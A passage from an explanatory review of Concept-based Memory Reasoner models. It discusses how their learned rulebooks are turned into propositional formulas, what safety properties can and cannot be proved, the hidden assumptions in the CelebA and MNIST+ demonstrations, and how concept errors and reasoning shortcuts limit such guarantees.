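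Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model used only the concepts, while a second had 500 additional unlabelled values and was also trained to answer correctly when given the true concepts. The second model was far more accurate (73.3% against 47.6%), predicted the concepts about equally well and improved more when a person corrected them. It also used the concepts in much the same way. Of the five quantities with the most weight for each species, the two models shared 4.3 on average, about as many as two separately trained copies of the concept-only model. When the second model was trained without the extra objective, the overlap was only 2.0.

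This is good evidence that a model with a sidechannel can still rely on its concepts. But the study did not include CMR, and its measures do not show whether a user can tell what the additional values contribute. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still depend heavily on the sidechannel for its answer.

CMR also only partly meets the condition about corrections. Suppose that on MNIST+* the encoder mistakes a 5 for a 3, the other digit is a 1, and a person corrects the concept. The rule for the sum 4 now fails, as it should. But the model can answer 6 only if the selector has put its weight on the rule that requires a 5. The selector works from the image, so the correction does not affect it, and the model may stop answering 4 without answering 6.

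## Proving properties of the rulebook, and what the proof assumes

To prove properties of the rulebook, Debot and colleagues turn it into one formula of propositional logic, the logic of statements that are either true or false. A property that follows from this formula holds for every input, whichever rule the selector chooses and whatever concepts the encoder predicts.

### From the rulebook to a formula

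The formula has one variable for each concept, one for the answer *y*, and one for each rule, which is true if the selector chooses that rule. It states that exactly one of the selection variables is true, and that the answer is "yes" if and only if the concepts satisfy the chosen rule. The paper's example has two rules, "*c*₁" and "*c*₁ and not *c*₂", with selection variables *s*₁ and *s*₂:

(*s*₁ ⊕ *s*₂) ∧ (*y* ⇔ (*s*₁ ∧ *c*₁) ∨ (*s*₂ ∧ *c*₁ ∧ ¬*c*₂))

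Here ⊕ means that exactly one of the two is true, and ∧, ∨, ¬ and ⇔ mean "and", "or", "not" and "if and only if". The paper does not test any properties on this formula, but there are only eight cases to check:

| *c*₁ | *c*₂ | Answer if the selector chooses "*c*₁" | Answer if it chooses "*c*₁ and not *c*₂" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes | no |
| true | false | yes | yes |
| false | true | no | no |
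| false | false | no | no |

The table proves "yes implies *c*₁", because both rules output "no" whenever *c*₁ is false. It also proves "*c*₁ and not *c*₂ implies yes", because both rules output "yes" in the second row. When both concepts are true, "yes implies not *c*₂" fails if the selector chooses the rule "*c*₁", and "*c*₁ implies yes" fails if it chooses the other rule.

A failed proof does not mean that the model will violate the property. The selector may have learned never to choose the rule "*c*₁" when *c*₂ is true, but the formula does not encode what the selector has learned.

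The formula also simplifies the model in two ways, and the paper does not work out the consequences. It assumes the selector chooses one rule, while CMR averages over all of them. This is harmless with hard concepts, because the average can exceed 50% only if at least one rule outputs "yes", and is 100% if they all do.

The formula also treats every concept as either true or false, so a guarantee can fail when concepts are soft. Suppose the only rule is "*c*₁ and *c*₂". The formula implies that the model answers "yes" when both are true. If the encoder gives each a probability of 0.6, both round to true, but the rule scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the model answers "no". Guarantees that rule out a "yes" still hold, because an output above 0.5 requires some rule with a score above 0.5. Every factor in that score must then be above 0.5, so the rule also holds after rounding. Debot and colleagues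 used hard concepts in their experiments, which avoids the problem.

### Reading guarantees from the rules

Many properties can be checked without writing out the formula. "Never answer 'apple' when 'blue' is active" holds exactly when every rule for "apple" contains "not blue", provided the concepts can take any combination of values. A rule containing "not blue" fails whenever "blue" is active. Any other rule either requires "blue" or ignores it. Some combination with "blue" active therefore satisfies that rule, because a CMR rule cannot require the same concept to be both active and inactive.

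Guaranteeing that the model *will* answer "yes" is much harder, because every rule must then accept the input. CMR's rulebook for digit sums is entirely correct but does not guarantee this. The sum 3 has four rules, for 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 3 + 0. If the concepts show a 1 and a 2, only one of these rules accepts them, and the formula allows the selector to choose any of the other three. The rulebook therefore proves that the predicted digits add up to 3 whenever the model answers "3", but it does not rule out the model missing some sums of 3.

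This affects how a designer phrases the task. For a self-driving car, "pedestrian implies brake" requires every rule for "brake" to accept every scene with a pedestrian. If the model instead decides whether to drive on, every rule for "drive on" only needs to include "not pedestrian".

To check properties automatically, Debot and colleagues used a simple program that tries every combination of concepts. This is easy for the 20 concepts of MNIST+, which have 1,048,576 combinations, but not feasible for the 112 in the bird data. For larger sets like this, they recommend established verification tools, which can search for a counterexample without listing every combination. Checking a property like the one about "blue" only requires looking at each rule once, even with 112 concepts. The tools become necessary when a property combines many concepts or depends on assumptions about which concepts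 can occur together.

### The two demonstrations

On MNIST+, Debot and colleagues verified that whenever the model answers "yes" for any sum, the concepts show at most one digit per image. This is also easy to see from the rules, because each one requires one digit per image and excludes the other nine.

The result is little evidence of the rulebook's effect in use, because the encoder already enforces the property. On this dataset, the encoder assigns a probability to each of the ten possible digits in an image, and these add up to 1. At most one digit can have a probability above 50% and count as true, so the property would hold even with a badly learned rulebook.

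The other demonstration, on CelebA, is a better test because the encoder predicts each facial attribute separately. Debot and colleagues report verifying "bald implies not wavy hair" for the model with 12 concepts. Its rulebook has three rules for "wavy hair". Two contain "not bald", but the third requires all 12 concepts to be true, including "bald", "blond hair" and "brown hair". The researchers treat that rule as always false, on the grounds that "bald" and "blond hair" cannot both be active.

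Nothing in the encoder prevents it from predicting "bald" and "blond hair" together. If it predicted all 12 concepts and the selector chose that rule, the model would predict "wavy hair" for a person it had also classed as bald. The proof therefore has to assume that the encoder never makes this combination of predictions. The gap is small in practice, since only one of the 4,096 combinations of 12 concepts violates the property, and it is very unlikely. But the paper claims verification for any possible input, and this step relies on a fact about people's hair that the network's predictions may not follow.

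An easy repair is to change "bald" from positive to negative in the offending rule. The proof would then need no assumption. The rule would still fail on practically every photograph, because it would still require blond and brown hair at once, along with nine other attributes.

The same reasoning also proves a property that the developers presumably did not want. Two of the three rules for "male" contain "not bald", and the third again requires all 12 concepts. Under the same assumption, this proves "bald implies not male", so the model cannot label anyone male whom it has classed as bald. Nobody can prove "bald implies not black hair", because one rule for "black hair" requires only that the person have neither arched eyebrows nor blond hair and that the image not be blurry. Debot and colleagues mention neither result, but together they make a good case for readable rulebooks, since a person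 can find both defects before deployment without looking at any photographs.

The proof about wavy hair needs stronger assumptions in the full CelebA model, which has 37 concepts. The paper lists four of this model's rules for "wavy hair", and two of them don't include "bald". One of those two requires brown hair and the other requires blond hair, so the proof would have to assume that the encoder never predicts "bald" together with brown or blond hair.

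### The conflict between accuracy and guarantees

For a given combination of concepts, the formula determines the answer only if all the rules agree. If one rule accepts the combination and another rejects it, the answer depends on which rule the selector picks. A guarantee about the answer can therefore cover only combinations where the selector's choice doesn't affect it, but CMR relies on that choice to stay accurate when concepts are missing. Debot and colleagues present CMR's universality and verifiability as separate strengths and do not discuss this conflict, but it follows from their definitions.

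The three rules in the universality proof are the extreme case. Whatever the concepts are, the empty rule accepts them and at least one of the other two rejects them, so both answers are always possible. The formula therefore implies only tautologies, such as "the answer is yes or no", which are true of any model.

The rulebook that CMR learned for restaurant reviews is no better in this respect. The empty rule for "positive" makes it impossible to guarantee anything like "never positive when the food is bad", and the empty rule for "negative" does the same for that verdict. Nobody can guarantee a "yes" either, because for each verdict one rule requires bad food and another requires that the food not be bad, so at least one rule always fails. Even "no review is both positive and negative" can't be proved, because the selector chooses separately for the two verdicts and could choose both empty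 rules. CMR was nevertheless more accurate on this dataset than all the other concept-based models.

A person can restore a guarantee by editing the rules. Making "food is bad" negative in every rule for "positive", including the empty one, ensures that the model never classifies a review as positive when it predicts bad food. However, the edited model will get some reviews wrong, because people sometimes write positive reviews of restaurants with bad food. Two of the learned rules for "positive" describe such reviews.

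Debot and colleagues also suggest that editing concepts' roles could remove biases and ensure counterfactual fairness, meaning that a decision would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. This claim seems too strong. If "male" is irrelevant in every rule for a decision, it has no effect when the rules are evaluated, but the selector still works from the photograph and could choose a stricter rule for women than for men. To exclude this, someone would have to check the selector as well or make all the rules give the same answer.

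### What the concepts mean

All these proofs are about the encoder's predictions, not the objects it describes. In a lecture at the University of Cambridge in early 2025, Barbiero asked students whether anyone can prove that a "classification head", the part of a model that turns concepts into an answer, is safe. The answer on the slide was "Safety depends on concepts' meaning!"

The lecture's formula, "not *c*₁ or *c*₂", shows why. If *c*₁ is "green light", *c*₂ is "ambulance" and the answer is "brake", the car brakes unless the light is green and there is no ambulance. If the encoder has learned the two concepts the wrong way round, every proof about the formula remains valid, but the car drives on only when there is an ambulance and the light is not green, which is the worst time to do so.

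Barbiero asked about models that learn concepts without labels, then presented CMR as a design that avoids the problem. Human labels make a complete swap unlikely, but they do not prevent ordinary mistakes. On MNIST+, where the rulebook was fully correct, all of CMR's errors disappeared once the developers corrected the concepts, so the errors came from concept prediction, which the proof does not cover. On CelebA, only 86.80% of CMR's individual concept predictions were correct.

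A proof can still narrow what developers need to test. If every rule for "apple" contains "not blue", the model can call a blue object an apple only when the encoder fails to detect the blue. The share of blue objects called apples therefore cannot exceed the share whose colour the encoder misses, which developers can estimate from labelled test images. Debot and colleagues report only average accuracy over all concepts, which is not enough to make this estimate. For example, if few people in a dataset are bald, an encoder that never predicts "bald" will be right about most photographs while missing every bald person. Even a good estimate would apply only to images similar to the test images.

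Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review a more systematic failure, the reasoning shortcut, in which a model gives correct answers that comply with its rules although it has learned the wrong meanings for its concepts. In their example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A model trained only on whether to stop can learn to activate "red light" for both, and it makes no mistakes in training because both require the same action. The rules then change to let the car proceed through a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. In an emergency, the car now drives on even when pedestrians are present, because the model has classed them as a red light. Marconato and colleagues point out that this also undermines formal verification, since a proof that the car always stops for pedestrians is worth little if the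 "pedestrian" concept does not detect them.

Their warning applies to models whose concepts have no direct labels, but every concept in CMR's experiments had a label. It is more relevant to the test in which H-CMR learned digit addition using supplied rules in place of many labels, because that kind of training can produce shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues found that when models must learn both concepts and rules without labels, existing methods often fail to meet the conditions for recovering the right concepts and rules, even with several countermeasures combined.

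### Later work on verification

H-CMR extends the proof to relationships between concepts. It stores rules for predicting concepts as well as answers, so Debot and colleagues can add the concept rules to the formula in the same way. Their example property is that whenever the model predicts "black wings", it predicts neither "white wings" nor "pigeon".

This could supply the missing step in the CelebA proof. If every rule for "blond hair" contained "not bald", the model could never predict both, and nobody would have to assume it. Some of the rules that H-CMR learned have this form. In the bird data, for instance, two of its rules for "black throat" require "not yellow throat". But H-CMR still predicts its starting concepts directly from the image with a neural network, so if "bald" and "blond hair" were both starting concepts, no rule would connect them. Debot and colleagues describe this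 kind of verification but report no experiment on it.

In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga prove a theorem about a different kind of verification, checking that a user can correctly predict what a model will do. This can be checked without testing every possible input if and only if a smaller set of concepts meets three conditions. The concepts must keep all the information the task needs, the answer must depend on the input only through them, and their names must match what the user means by them.

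CMR fails the dependence condition when its selector adds information from the image. The paper handles this by counting the model's parameters, in CMR's case the chosen rule, among the things the user knows. The user can then easily check the step from rule to answer, but this approach leaves out how the selector chose the rule, as the thermostat comparison did.

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, of which Barbiero is the first of seven authors, is more ambitious. Its abstract offers a formal framework for verifying compliance with safety standards and regulations, but the main text contains no worked example. One of its four requirements is that a concept such as "red" must apply to the same objects for the model as for the user. This is the right requirement for a safety proof, but the paper overstates its case when it says that concept bottleneck models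 meet it "by construction". Training on human labels brings the encoder's concepts closer to their human meanings, but CMR's error rate on CelebA shows how much the two can still differ.

The 2024 CMR paper left tests against safety specifications in "more realistic, safety critical domains" to future work. The H-CMR paper and Barbiero's two papers on defining interpretability report no such tests. These papers report verifying only two properties on trained models, the one about digits and the one about bald celebrities.
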